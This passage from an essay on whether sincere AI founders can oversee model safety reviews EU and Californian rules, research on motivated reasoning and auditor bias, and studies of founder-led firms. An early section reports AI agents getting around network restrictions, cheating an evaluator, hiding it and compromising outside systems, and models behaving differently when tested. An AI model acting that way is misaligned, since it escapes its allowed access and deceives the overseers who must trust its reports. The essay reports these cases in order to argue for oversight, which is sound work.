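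Founders can also miss a failure. Gadinis notes that Anthropic warns investors of several gaps in what it can see. Its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. A stronger commitment to safety would not by itself close any of these gaps.

OpenAI had a serious failure of this kind in 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions between May and July. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic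 scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

These problems could go unnoticed even if everyone at both companies was sincere. Someone had to look again to find them, but it is less clear that the reviewer had to be independent, since Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records. However, Anthropic did that search after a rival's disclosure, and an overseer with a standing duty to look for such incidents might have found them sooner.

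### When founders leave or change their minds

According to TIME, Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to developing powerful AI safely. After he left to start Anthropic, other people had to decide what the charter required. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and also joined Anthropic. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had a lot more to do.

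Tallarita therefore wants commitments to stay enforceable even if the original decision-makers leave or change their minds. A founder's sincerity today does not ensure this, because the founder cannot guarantee that a successor will be equally sincere. The founder's own views may also change, perhaps for reasons that seem good at the time.

An independent office with written powers can outlast the person who holds it, but only if someone replaces them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the trust's first five members, resigned before taking a government job in 2024. His seat was still empty when TIME reported on the trust that spring.

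### A say for the people at risk

People exposed to a serious risk should have a say in it, even if the founder is sincere and never makes a mistake. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation is the right choice. Toner quoted Amodei as putting the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. Most people who would suffer from such a catastrophe have no vote at Anthropic and never agreed to let its founders decide for them.

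Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME in 2024 that governing AI that matches human abilities is a job for governments. He thought Anthropic had designed its structure well, and better than OpenAI had, but he called such structures "extremely illegitimate" as a way of governing AI that capable.

The argument that the public should have a say in these decisions gives little support to oversight by a company's own risk officer or an auditor it hires. Either might catch more mistakes than the founder, but the public chose neither. An elected government has a better claim to represent the public, though it answers only to its own citizens and a dangerous model could harm people anywhere. The public also includes people who would benefit from a release, such as patients waiting for a new drug, so giving it a say would not always mean more delay.

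### What European and Californian law requires

Neither the European Union nor California forbids a founder from holding the oversight role. The EU comes closer with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a way for developers to meet their duties under its AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code. The part on the most advanced models, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for large-scale risks into four parts. The table shows the arrangement the Code recommends for large companies.

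| Responsibility | Who holds it | Could a founder who is chief executive hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or a suitable independent body | No express bar on sitting on the committee |
| Ownership, or managing the risks | Executives who run research or product development | Yes |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development | No, if the founder is also responsible for that work |
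| Assurance | A chief auditor or similar, who reports to the board or an independent body | No express bar, though the job is to check management's work |

The rule on monitoring clearly rejects dual-hatting. It would rule out a chief science officer who doubled as Anthropic's RSO, if Anthropic presented the RSO as its monitoring executive. But the rule isn't a ban, because a company that adopts the whole arrangement is presumed to have divided responsibilities properly, while another company may try to show that a different division suits its structure. Smaller companies can follow a looser version. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers may also ignore the Code and comply with the Act in some other way. The overview gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcement.

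The Code also doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto, so a founder could appoint an independent risk officer and release the model over that officer's objections. Developers don't need approval from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, before a release. They must give it a report on the model's risks by the time the model goes on the market, but if the office thinks they are acting in good faith, they can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

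Some companies fall far short of even the Code's recommendations. Future of Life Institute (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found no published safety framework for some developers. Under the heading of audit, it cites Anthropic's requirement to audit its security programme, which is narrower than checking how well the company judges the risks of its models.

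California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks and how their internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework. These provisions don't specify who should be in charge, so a company could comply by publishing a framework in which its founder makes every release decision alone, as long as that description was accurate.

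The law does more to address performance and buried failures. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the risk of death or serious injury is imminent. Except in some cases where a model deceives its developer, an incident counts only if it has already caused serious harm, so a company could leave many near misses unreported. SB 53 also extends whistleblower protections, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, which gives employees a way to bypass a founder who won't listen. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) judged the regime "foundational but limited" and asked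 whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risks.

### What an independent overseer would need to know

Insiders' advantage over independent overseers in judging AI risk is smaller than it seems. If Toner is right that the science of measuring AI risk is immature, insiders don't have a reliable method either. They know much less about what a model will do when millions of people use it than about how they built it. This weakens the main objection to independent oversight, which is that independent people know too little and so could misunderstand a test and block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

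To close the rest of the gap, an overseer would need time to work with the model before release, with and without its safeguards. The overseer would also need raw test results, incident records and the freedom to question staff privately. In September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same. If the companies keep this promise, overseers' ignorance will be a much weaker reason to leave decisions to founders. When a company can't safely publish information, Toner suggests that auditors licensed by a federal authority could check the company's statements in confidence.

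Access is of little use without enough skilled people. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They assumed the rules would cover 5 to 15 developers, which would mean roughly 7 to 20 staff for each. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could cross the Act's computing-power threshold within a few years, and 100 people could not examine all of them closely.

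Governments can hire such people. The same experts noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited technical specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, hiring quickly and paying far more than government usually does. But a specialist who hopes to return to one of these companies has a reason not to annoy it. Under the Code, independent outside evaluators must not depend on the developer for money or be under its control. A good conflict-of-interest policy would also have to cover the jobs evaluators might want next.

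Overseers also need computing power. Under the Code, testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and a badly equipped overseer could declare a model harmless because it failed to find what the model can do. Overseers need time too. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long it takes to build its systems alongside how long it takes to check them. If a company produces a new model every six weeks and a proper check takes three months, even an expert overseer with full access will fall further behind with each release.

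## Whether commitment protects judgement

An independent overseer adds little if the founder already reads the evidence fairly. Relying on the founder therefore assumes that someone who sincerely wants AI to be safe will notice a danger in their own model about as readily as a stranger would, even when stopping would hurt a company they spent years building. The relevant experiments tested students, auditors and other workers, not AI founders. Most of them still count against this assumption, though some of the best-known results are less reliable than their fame suggests.

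### Wanting the right answer and wanting a particular answer

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants, usually without knowing it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer, and this affects which memories, rules and arguments come to mind. For example, people who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and form a theory of why their personality suits them to study. They feel objective because each step seems reasonable, and they don't notice that they also know things that support the opposite conclusion.

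However, Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and that strong evidence often forces them to give it up. A founder would probably accept that a model was dangerous if it had just helped a tester design a working weapon. They are more likely to believe what they want when results are worrying but inconclusive, because a clever person can build a respectable case either way.

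A founder who wants the world to be safe also wants the new model to be safe, so a commitment to safety gives them a preferred answer rather than only a goal of being accurate. That answer also keeps customers happy and lets the founder go on believing that starting the company was a good idea. Some founders may fear a catastrophe so much that they look harder for warning signs than anyone else would. That fear would push their judgement the other way, but the two pressures would cancel out only by luck.

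In the 1970s, critics of this research pointed out that people might reach self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions fit what they already believed. A founder who has hired careful people, for example, has good reason to expect a safe model. But whether the founder is influenced by that expectation or by a wish for the model to be safe, they will need more evidence than a stranger would to conclude that it is dangerous.

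Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by assigning people to sides at random. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which participants read the same legal case file, then tried to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff or defendant. Each side tended to think that a fair settlement was one that favoured it. In one version, participants who learned their side only after reading the file were less biased and settled more often than those who learned it beforehand.

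If the participants had only been exaggerating to get a better deal, it shouldn't have mattered much when they learned their side. The result suggests that people who know their side read the file differently, and Babcock and Loewenstein concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. They also found it in a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, who were bargaining over real contracts. Negotiations broke down less often when researchers took steps to reduce the bias.

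A founder has taken a side before the test results arrive, while an outside reviewer with no stake in the release comes closer to reading the evidence before forming a view.

### Auditors and moral seduction

Auditors are a harder test, because their job is to check other people's claims and their professional rules forbid bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company whose accounting they were judging had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Excluding nine who later withdrew their answers, auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

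This difference is modest. A second measure, how favourably the auditors valued the disputed items, showed a difference in the same direction that was not statistically significant. But the two groups differed only in whom they imagined working for, and the auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of their consent form included the words "independence and bias". Years of experience made no difference to their answers.

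Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, to find out what causes the bias. The volunteers, mostly in their twenties, worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of accounting and finance professors had set, so they had nothing to gain by favouring their clients. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

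The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not how much. They estimated that it accounted for about $1 million of the gap between the two sides, which was actually almost $8 million. A founder who admits to being biased and tries to correct for it may therefore correct far too little.

Moore and colleagues also varied the advisers' pay. Some earned a flat fee, some earned a share of their client's gains, and some hoped that the client would reward them with more business. How they were paid had no significant effect on their private estimates. In the last experiment everyone earned a flat fee, and a gap of about $5 million remained. The gap did not differ significantly between advisers who had got to know their clients and those who never met them. Having a side seems to have been enough to produce the gap.

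If so, the Anthropic founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity would protect their judgement less than one might hope, since a founder with no money at stake would still have a side. But the payments in these experiments were a few dollars, and billions may well bias people more than nine dollars did. Experiments of this size could also easily miss a moderate effect.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, used the term "moral seduction" for the way such pressures build up over a career without anyone deciding to be corrupt. They used a hypothetical auditor to suggest how Arthur Andersen might have come to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In the first year, the auditor lets through a practice at the edge of the rules. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting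 would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and client are working together to hide what they did in earlier years.

Something similar could happen with AI models. A company releases a model despite a borderline test result, nothing terrible happens, and a slightly worse result looks acceptable the next time. A founder could take each step in good faith. But the four-year story is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured how often good people gradually lower their standards this way.

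Moral seduction also complicates the case for independent oversight, because Arthur Andersen was supposed to be the independent overseer. Its clients chose it, paid it and often hired its staff. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, although researchers disagree about whether those fees biased the audits. Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. The auditing research therefore supports oversight by people the founder can't hire, reward or overrule, rather than by a friendly risk officer the founder appoints.

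Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, found a much larger effect in a role-playing exercise about Panalba, a dangerous drug. None of the 57 groups that played the company's managers under ordinary instructions would take the drug off the market, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. Yet 97% of people who answered a questionnaire about that decision called it irresponsible. Players in a game may behave as they imagine executives do. The exercise shows how strongly a business role can affect people, but none of these players had gone into the drug business to make drugs safer, so it doesn't show whether such a commitment would have protected them.

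### Sticking with a bad decision

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, about 240 people played an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two product lines would get extra development money, and others read that somebody else had chosen. All then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two lines. People gave far more to a failing line if they had picked it themselves.

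This result has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no sign of escalation. Participants gave more to whichever product line had done well, and who had chosen it made almost no difference ($p = 0.83$). FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

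Staw asked the people who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, and Białek and colleagues left that step out. The difference might matter for founders, because a founder who has spent years defending a strategy to staff and investors is more like the people in Staw's version.

Experiments with real rewards suggest that the sunk cost effect exists but that most people resist it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. Only 23% kept the worse lottery. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue things they own.

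Banks provide better evidence about senior managers. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. After a change of senior management, banks tended to set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans. Losses did not predict changes of management, so the banks were probably not just replacing managers whose loans had gone bad. The pattern fits escalation, since managers who had approved a loan would have more reason than their successors to keep hoping it would be repaid.

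But new managers have another reason to report losses early, since people will blame their predecessors. In *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, Sarkar and colleagues studied Indian banks whose chief executives leave at a fixed retirement age, so the timing doesn't depend on the state of the loans. The new chief executives also set aside more for future losses, and they cut lending. Sarkar and colleagues think the new executives were managing their own risk. They reject the explanation that the old ones had been propping up failing borrowers to hide bad loans, as escalation might have led us to expect.

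A newcomer may therefore judge more harshly, but not more fairly, than the person who made the original decision. In an AI company, that harshness would still help to catch dangerous models, but it would also delay some safe ones. The gentler remedy is to keep the founder and let someone else decide whether to continue. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this kind of separation in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* and found only conditional support for it.

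### Feeling entitled by good works

Moral licensing is the idea that doing good in one area makes people feel freer to behave badly in another. On this theory, a founder who had turned down a military contract or pledged a fortune to charity might hold themselves to a lower standard when a test result was inconvenient.

The largest workplace experiment on this tested ordinary workers. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 people for a short job, which Chicago Booth describes as online transcription. They paid part of the wages upfront, so that workers could shirk by taking the money and doing nothing, or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. The workers did not know they were in a study. When the firm introduced socially responsible activities, 24% more of them shirked. Their earlier working paper, with more than 3,000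 workers, reported a 20% increase.

We can learn little about founders from this, because the good works were the employer's idea and the workers who misbehaved were cheating that employer, not endangering the public. Other researchers have also struggled to reproduce some of the classic laboratory results on licensing. Good behaviour can also lead people to keep behaving well, particularly if they find their work meaningful, as most founders presumably do. Licensing is therefore a weak argument against trusting founders. If it matters at an AI company at all, it may matter more among the staff, who could feel that they have done their part for safety by working there.

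### Whether trying to be accurate helps

The best psychological argument for trusting committed founders comes from research on accuracy goals, which experimenters usually create by making mistakes matter more. In studies reviewed by Kunda, people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes when they knew that they would have to justify their judgement or that it would affect someone's life. In a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim, people who expected to justify themselves were better at predicting how others would answer a personality test, and less overconfident about their predictions. A founder who thinks a mistake could cause a catastrophe has about as strong a reason to be accurate as anyone could have.

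However, a founder has a reason to prefer one answer, unlike the people in these studies. The advisers in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments also had a preferred answer, and they stayed biased even with a bonus for accuracy. But the bonus was only $3, a much weaker incentive than fear of a catastrophe.

Trying harder also works only if people have a better method to switch to. Incentives and warnings did not remove hindsight bias, and in one study people who expected to justify themselves focused more on irrelevant details. Since there is no agreed method for assessing the dangers of a new model, a founder can try hard without knowing how to do better. Haste worsens several of these biases, which is a reason to worry about release dates that companies set before testing ends.

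Expertise is not a reliable protection either. The legal scholar Dan Kahan notes in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports. Białek and colleagues found no link between escalation and skill with numbers, though they observed little escalation. Ronayne and colleagues found that a capacity for reflection helped predict who would stick with the worse lottery. An expert founder will spot technical problems that others miss. But Kunda argues that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it, and an expert can usually think of more justifications.

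In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock described how accountability helps under some conditions and does harm under others. Tetlock also co-wrote the 2006 article on auditors, which applies this research to conflicts of interest. People tend to drift towards what they know their audience wants to hear, often unconsciously, and once they have made a decision they tend to look for reasons why it was right. Moore and colleagues suggest that people think more self-critically if they answer to experts whose respect they need and whose views they can't easily guess.

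In experiments by Tetlock that Kunda describes, people were less biased if they learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements. Learning this after seeing the evidence but before giving a judgement made no difference.

Anthropic's procedure partly meets this standard. The chief executive knows in advance that colleagues will criticise the draft Risk Report, but the board and the trust usually hear of the decision only afterwards, when the chief executive and the RSO have reason to defend it. An expert overseer with a vote before the decision could improve it even without using that vote, because the founder would read the test results knowing that the overseer had to be convinced. The overseer's views would need to be hard for the founder to predict, so most of the founder's old friends would be unsuitable.

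### When a delay looks like the unsafe choice

So far the founder's wish for safety has conflicted with the company's interests, but the two can also align. Suppose a founder believes that advanced AI is coming whoever builds it, and that their own company is more careful than its closest rival. Tests of a new model then turn up something worrying. The founder thinks a three-month delay would cut the chance of this model causing a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, but would make the rival more likely to take the lead.

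Let $b$ be the reduction in risk from the delay, $q$ the increase in the chance that the rival takes the lead, and $d$ the extra chance of a catastrophe if it does. The delay makes the world safer only if

$$b > q \times d.$$

Here $b$ is 0.01. Suppose the founder thinks the delay would raise the rival's chance of leading by 10 percentage points, and that the rival's lead would make catastrophe 5 points more likely. Then $q \times d = 0.005$, which is less than $b$, so the founder should wait. If the founder doubles both guesses, $q \times d$ becomes 0.02. The delay then looks more dangerous than releasing the worrying model, and a founder who cares only about safety will release it.

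Safety tests can't settle which guesses are right, because they provide evidence about $b$, while $q$ and $d$ depend on how a race will go and how responsible a competitor will be. High guesses are also flattering, because they imply that the founder's company is both important and good. These conditions are close to ideal for motivated reasoning, even in a founder who is neither greedy nor dishonest.

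Nor would caring more about safety fix the mistake. Let $V$ be the value that the founder puts on avoiding a catastrophe and $C$ the cost of the delay to the company. The founder will wait if

$$V \times (b - q \times d) > C.$$

A larger $V$ helps when the bracket is positive, because a committed founder will then accept a cost that a merely commercial one would not. But if the founder has overestimated $q$ or $d$ enough to make the bracket negative, no value of $V$ will produce a delay, and a more committed founder will be more certain that going ahead is right.

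The founder may be right about rivals, and an overseer who refused to think about them would sometimes hold back a careful company and help a reckless one. But the overseer can check the founder's guesses about rivals. The founder could write them down before the test results come in, so that he or she can't quietly inflate them after a bad result. The overseer can also ask whether the founder would accept the same argument from a rival, since every leading company can make it and they can't all be the most careful.

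Anthropic already requires approval from the board and the trust for a Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose much of the same risk anyway. But that rule might not cover a founder who argues instead that a delay would put a worse company in charge.

### From students, auditors and bankers to founders

Having a side probably affects AI founders' judgement too. It affected students' private estimates, auditors' professional opinions and the views of people negotiating real contracts, mainly where the evidence was open to interpretation, as the results of AI safety tests often are.

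The size of the effect in founders is much harder to estimate. The advisers had just met their clients or never met them, whereas a founder may have given a decade to the company, so the bias could be far stronger. But unlike the volunteers, founders can take weeks over a decision, repeat a test and listen to staff who disagree with them. An eight-point difference in how often auditors approve doubtful accounts can't be turned into a probability that a founder will miss a dangerous model.

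Bankers get feedback that founders may not. Borrowers eventually stop repaying a bad loan, whoever approved it, but a model's dangerous ability may go unnoticed until somebody uses it. On the other hand, the bankers had not chosen their careers out of fear of bad loans. The biggest gap in this research is that none of these experiments singled out people who entered a field because they feared the harm it could do. Defenders of founders can fairly say that such people might behave differently.

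If founders are biased in this way, the bias weakens their ability to notice danger more than their willingness to stop. A founder could sincerely promise to halt any model that looked dangerous and keep that promise for years without halting one, because none looked dangerous enough to them.

A company could fairly easily test whether its leaders' judgement changes when they know which model is their own. It could remove the names from its test results and a rival's, ask its executives which model they would hold back, then restore the names and see whether they change their minds.

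## What studies of founder-led firms and risk officers show

Most of the psychological experiments gave people a role for about an hour, whereas founders and risk officers hold theirs for years. Researchers have studied both in real companies, but with different measures. Most studies of founders measure how much money they made for shareholders. The main studies of chief risk officers measure how much risk banks took before and during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

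### Founders and shareholders' returns

Large companies still run by their founders have tended to do well for investors. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied 2,327 large listed US firms from 1992 to 2002, of which 361 had a founder as chief executive for at least part of the period. An investor who held equal amounts of the founder-led firms and updated the list every July would have earned 8.3% a year more than a standard model of stock returns predicts. Technology companies, many of which still had their founders, did very well in the 1990s, but the figure was still 5.8% without them. It fell to 4.4% after Fahlenbrach allowed for differences in industry, size, the chief executive's shareholding and many other factors.

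Founders also took bigger risks. Firms spent up to 22% more on research and development under a founder than under a successor, and up to 38% more on capital such as buildings and equipment. The median annual share price volatility was 46% at founder-led firms and 34% at other firms.

Fahlenbrach's explanation is that founders often see the company as their life's achievement, so they plan further ahead, and that they have the power to carry out their plans. Founders also own more of their companies, 11% on average compared with 2% for other chief executives. But their firms still did better after Fahlenbrach allowed for ownership, which fits stewardship theory's claim that money is not their only motive.

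Fahlenbrach also discusses a less reassuring trait, tolerance of ambiguity. Psychologists define intolerance of ambiguity as a tendency to see ambiguous situations as threats, and in earlier research entrepreneurs handled such situations better than bankers did. That tolerance is useful when deciding whether to enter a new market, but someone reading an inconclusive safety test probably ought to see it as a threat.

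The main problem with these results is that good performance might explain why the founder is still there. The sample also leaves out founders whose companies failed early, because Fahlenbrach drew it from lists of large firms. Fahlenbrach used statistical methods to separate cause from effect for company value and investment, but not for stock returns, and could not fully explain why investors had not bid up the shares of founder-led firms in advance.

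Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance*, tested whether having a founder as chief executive affects a company's performance. To do this, they needed factors that change the chance of a founder being in charge but don't otherwise affect performance. They used the share of a company's founders who had died before the study began and the number of founders it started with. Deaths reduce the number of founders who could be chief executive, and a company that started with more founders is more likely to have one left to run it.

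Their sample was 321 Fortune 500 firms from 1992 to 1999, of which 50 had a founder as chief executive at some point. They measured performance mainly by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets, which averaged 2.05. In a simple comparison, Q was about 0.37 higher when a founder was in charge. When they used founders' deaths and the number of founders to isolate the founder's effect, one method gave 0.78 and another gave 3, which they thought too large to believe. All three estimates were positive, but they vary so widely that they are not a very reliable guide to the size of the effect.

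Adams and colleagues also found that good performance made founders more likely to leave, which weakens the suspicion that founders look good only because successful ones stay. The version published in 2009 reported that founders tended to leave after either unusually good or unusually bad results, and took a "largely positive view of founder control". The study's weak point is its use of founders' deaths to isolate the effect of founder control. Companies whose founders have died are mostly old, and old companies may be worth less for reasons unrelated to who runs them. Adams and colleagues adjusted for firms' age, but may not have captured all the other ways old companies differ from young ones.

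Some older evidence supports the other side. Adams and colleagues describe a 1985 study of sudden executive deaths, which found that share prices rose on average after a founder died but barely moved after other executives died. Founders may have been keeping too much of the profits for themselves. Or investors may have expected a takeover once the founder's large block of shares was broken up, in which case the price rise is weak evidence of how well the founder had managed the company.

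### Why returns do not measure harm

Even a perfect estimate of what founders do for shareholders would not show how safe they are, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a release has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe. If nothing goes wrong, the company gains $G$. If there is a catastrophe, shareholders lose the company's whole value $K$, while the total harm to everyone, including them, is $H$. The shareholders' expected gain is

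$$(1-p)G - pK,$$

but the expected gain for everyone together, leaving aside any benefit to customers, is

$$(1-p)G - pH.$$

Suppose a company worth $100 billion can gain $10 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the company and do $10 trillion of harm in total. Shareholders can expect to gain $8.9 billion from the release, while society as a whole can expect to lose about $90 billion. The release would be worthwhile only if customers benefited by roughly $90 billion. The company could make ten such releases and still have a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. In that case its shares would have done very well, and a researcher who looked only at returns would count its founder as a success.

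Shareholders can also spread their money over many companies, so they can back founders who take large risks, as long as the winners make up for the losers. The public can't protect itself from a catastrophe this way. The higher spending and more volatile shares that Fahlenbrach found may therefore suit investors but still be a poor qualification for overseeing risk.

The founder studies in this section examine how founders run their companies and how accurately they judge their own prospects. None of the studies counts accidents or injuries to the public, so they offer only indirect evidence about public safety.

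### Management and overconfidence

In *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?*, Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun (2017) found that founder-led manufacturers scored lower on everyday management than other manufacturers. They used a survey of about 13,400 manufacturers in 32 countries. Interviewers asked plant managers open questions about how their firms worked and then scored 18 practices from 1 to 5, without telling the managers about the scoring. Firms whose founder was both owner and chief executive averaged 2.5, compared with almost 3 for other firms.

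The gap was twice as large for monitoring and setting targets as for managing people. Monitoring here means tracking what goes on inside the firm and using the information to improve. This is the closest that any of the founder studies comes to the first of the three conditions for stopping a dangerous release, which is noticing the danger. However, a factory manager who doesn't track defects is very different from a founder who misreads a dangerous-capability test.

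Much of the gap has other causes. Founder-run firms were smaller and younger, and more of them were in poorer countries. Within the same country, they scored 0.41 standard deviations lower than other firms, and the difference fell to 0.14 after Bennett and colleagues allowed for size, age, industry, staff education and similar factors. Founder-run firms were also 9.4% less productive. These are correlations from firms with 50 to 5,000 employees, so they don't contradict Fahlenbrach's results for some of the largest companies in America.

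Bennett and colleagues followed firms over time, which gave slightly better evidence about cause. Between interviews, 167 of the founder-run firms moved to another form of ownership or control. Their scores rose significantly, while other firms that changed owners showed no improvement. The largest gain came where the founder remained the main owner but an outside manager took the top job. Bennett and colleagues concluded that founders' hands-on role, more than their ownership, might be holding management back. But firms don't change hands at random, so the new managers may have arrived just as the firms were ready to improve.

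One possible reason founders put up with worse management is that they don't know about it. When interviewers asked plant managers to rate how well the rest of their company was run, managers at founder-led firms tended to overrate it compared with managers elsewhere. These managers were the founders' employees, so their ratings don't directly show what the founders believed. Another possibility is that formal procedures get in the way of things founders enjoy, such as backing a pet project or hiring people they know.

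Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared founders with hired chief executives at S&P 1500 companies, a broad group of listed US firms, from 2008 to 2012. They defined overconfidence as overestimating one's own abilities, judgement or prospects and underestimating risk. Founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in calls with investors. They were also more likely to issue earnings forecasts that turned out too high, and the way they held stock options suggested they thought their shares were undervalued.

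The forecasts are better evidence than cheerful tweets, which may just be good salesmanship, but they may not measure overconfidence alone. The finance researchers Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021) compared common measures of overconfidence with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities and found that the measures based on stock options and earnings forecasts picked up traits of less able people as well as overconfident ones. Two of the four measures that Lee and colleagues used may therefore partly reflect lower ability. Lower ability would be a different explanation from overconfidence, but it would not mean that founders are any better at judging risk.

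Overconfidence differs from motivated reasoning because someone can be overconfident without wanting a particular answer. Founders may be prone to it because few new ventures succeed, so people who start one anyway are likely to be unusually confident in their own chances. A founder who warns the public about AI would probably look like a pessimist in a count of negative words, but could still be overconfident about their own company's ability to prevent the disaster they warn about.

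*Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* reports similar evidence from outside the United States. In a large survey of Chinese chief executives, founders took more risks than hired managers, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. Surprisingly, the link between founders and risk was weaker when the chief executive also chaired the board. Taking the chair away from a founder, a common recommendation in corporate governance, may not be enough to make the company more cautious.

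### How founder control ages

Many founders keep control of their companies through dual-class shares, which give them more votes per share than other investors have. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) reports that over 40% of the US companies that went public in 2025 had dual-class shares.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that the case for dual-class control weakens with time. A founder's vision may be worth protecting when a company is young, but eventually the company carries it out, or the market changes and the company needs other skills. Founders also usually sell shares while keeping their votes, so they bear a shrinking share of the losses from their own bad decisions. They have little reason to give up control, because they enjoy all the benefits of holding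 it. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore wanted dual-class structures to expire after a set number of years unless the other shareholders voted to extend them.

Stock market evidence broadly supports them. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, matched dual-class firms with similar single-class ones between 1980 and 2019. At the end of the year they went public, the dual-class firms had a Tobin's Q 14% higher on average. Seven to nine years later, they began to trade at a discount. The early premium was concentrated in firms with relatively young founders in senior management, which is consistent with investors paying for the founder's vision. Only about 20% of the firms gave up their dual-class shares within a decade.

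Cremers and colleagues warn that firms choose their own share structures, so founder control may not be what causes the early valuation premium or the later discount. Investors competing to get into a fashionable company may let its founder keep extra votes, and the valuation may then fall because the company is no longer in fashion.

Kim and colleagues used data from 1971 to 2022 to follow about 230 firms that adopted dual-class shares after going public. Their Tobin's Q rose by 0.21 compared with firms that kept a single class, but the advantage had essentially disappeared ten years later. Investors seemed to expect this pattern. When firms no more than 12 years old announced the change, their shares gained an average of 2.9% more than expected, while the reaction for older firms was 3.5 percentage points worse. The firms chose when to change, which could bias the comparison, although they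 and the single-class firms had been on similar paths beforehand.

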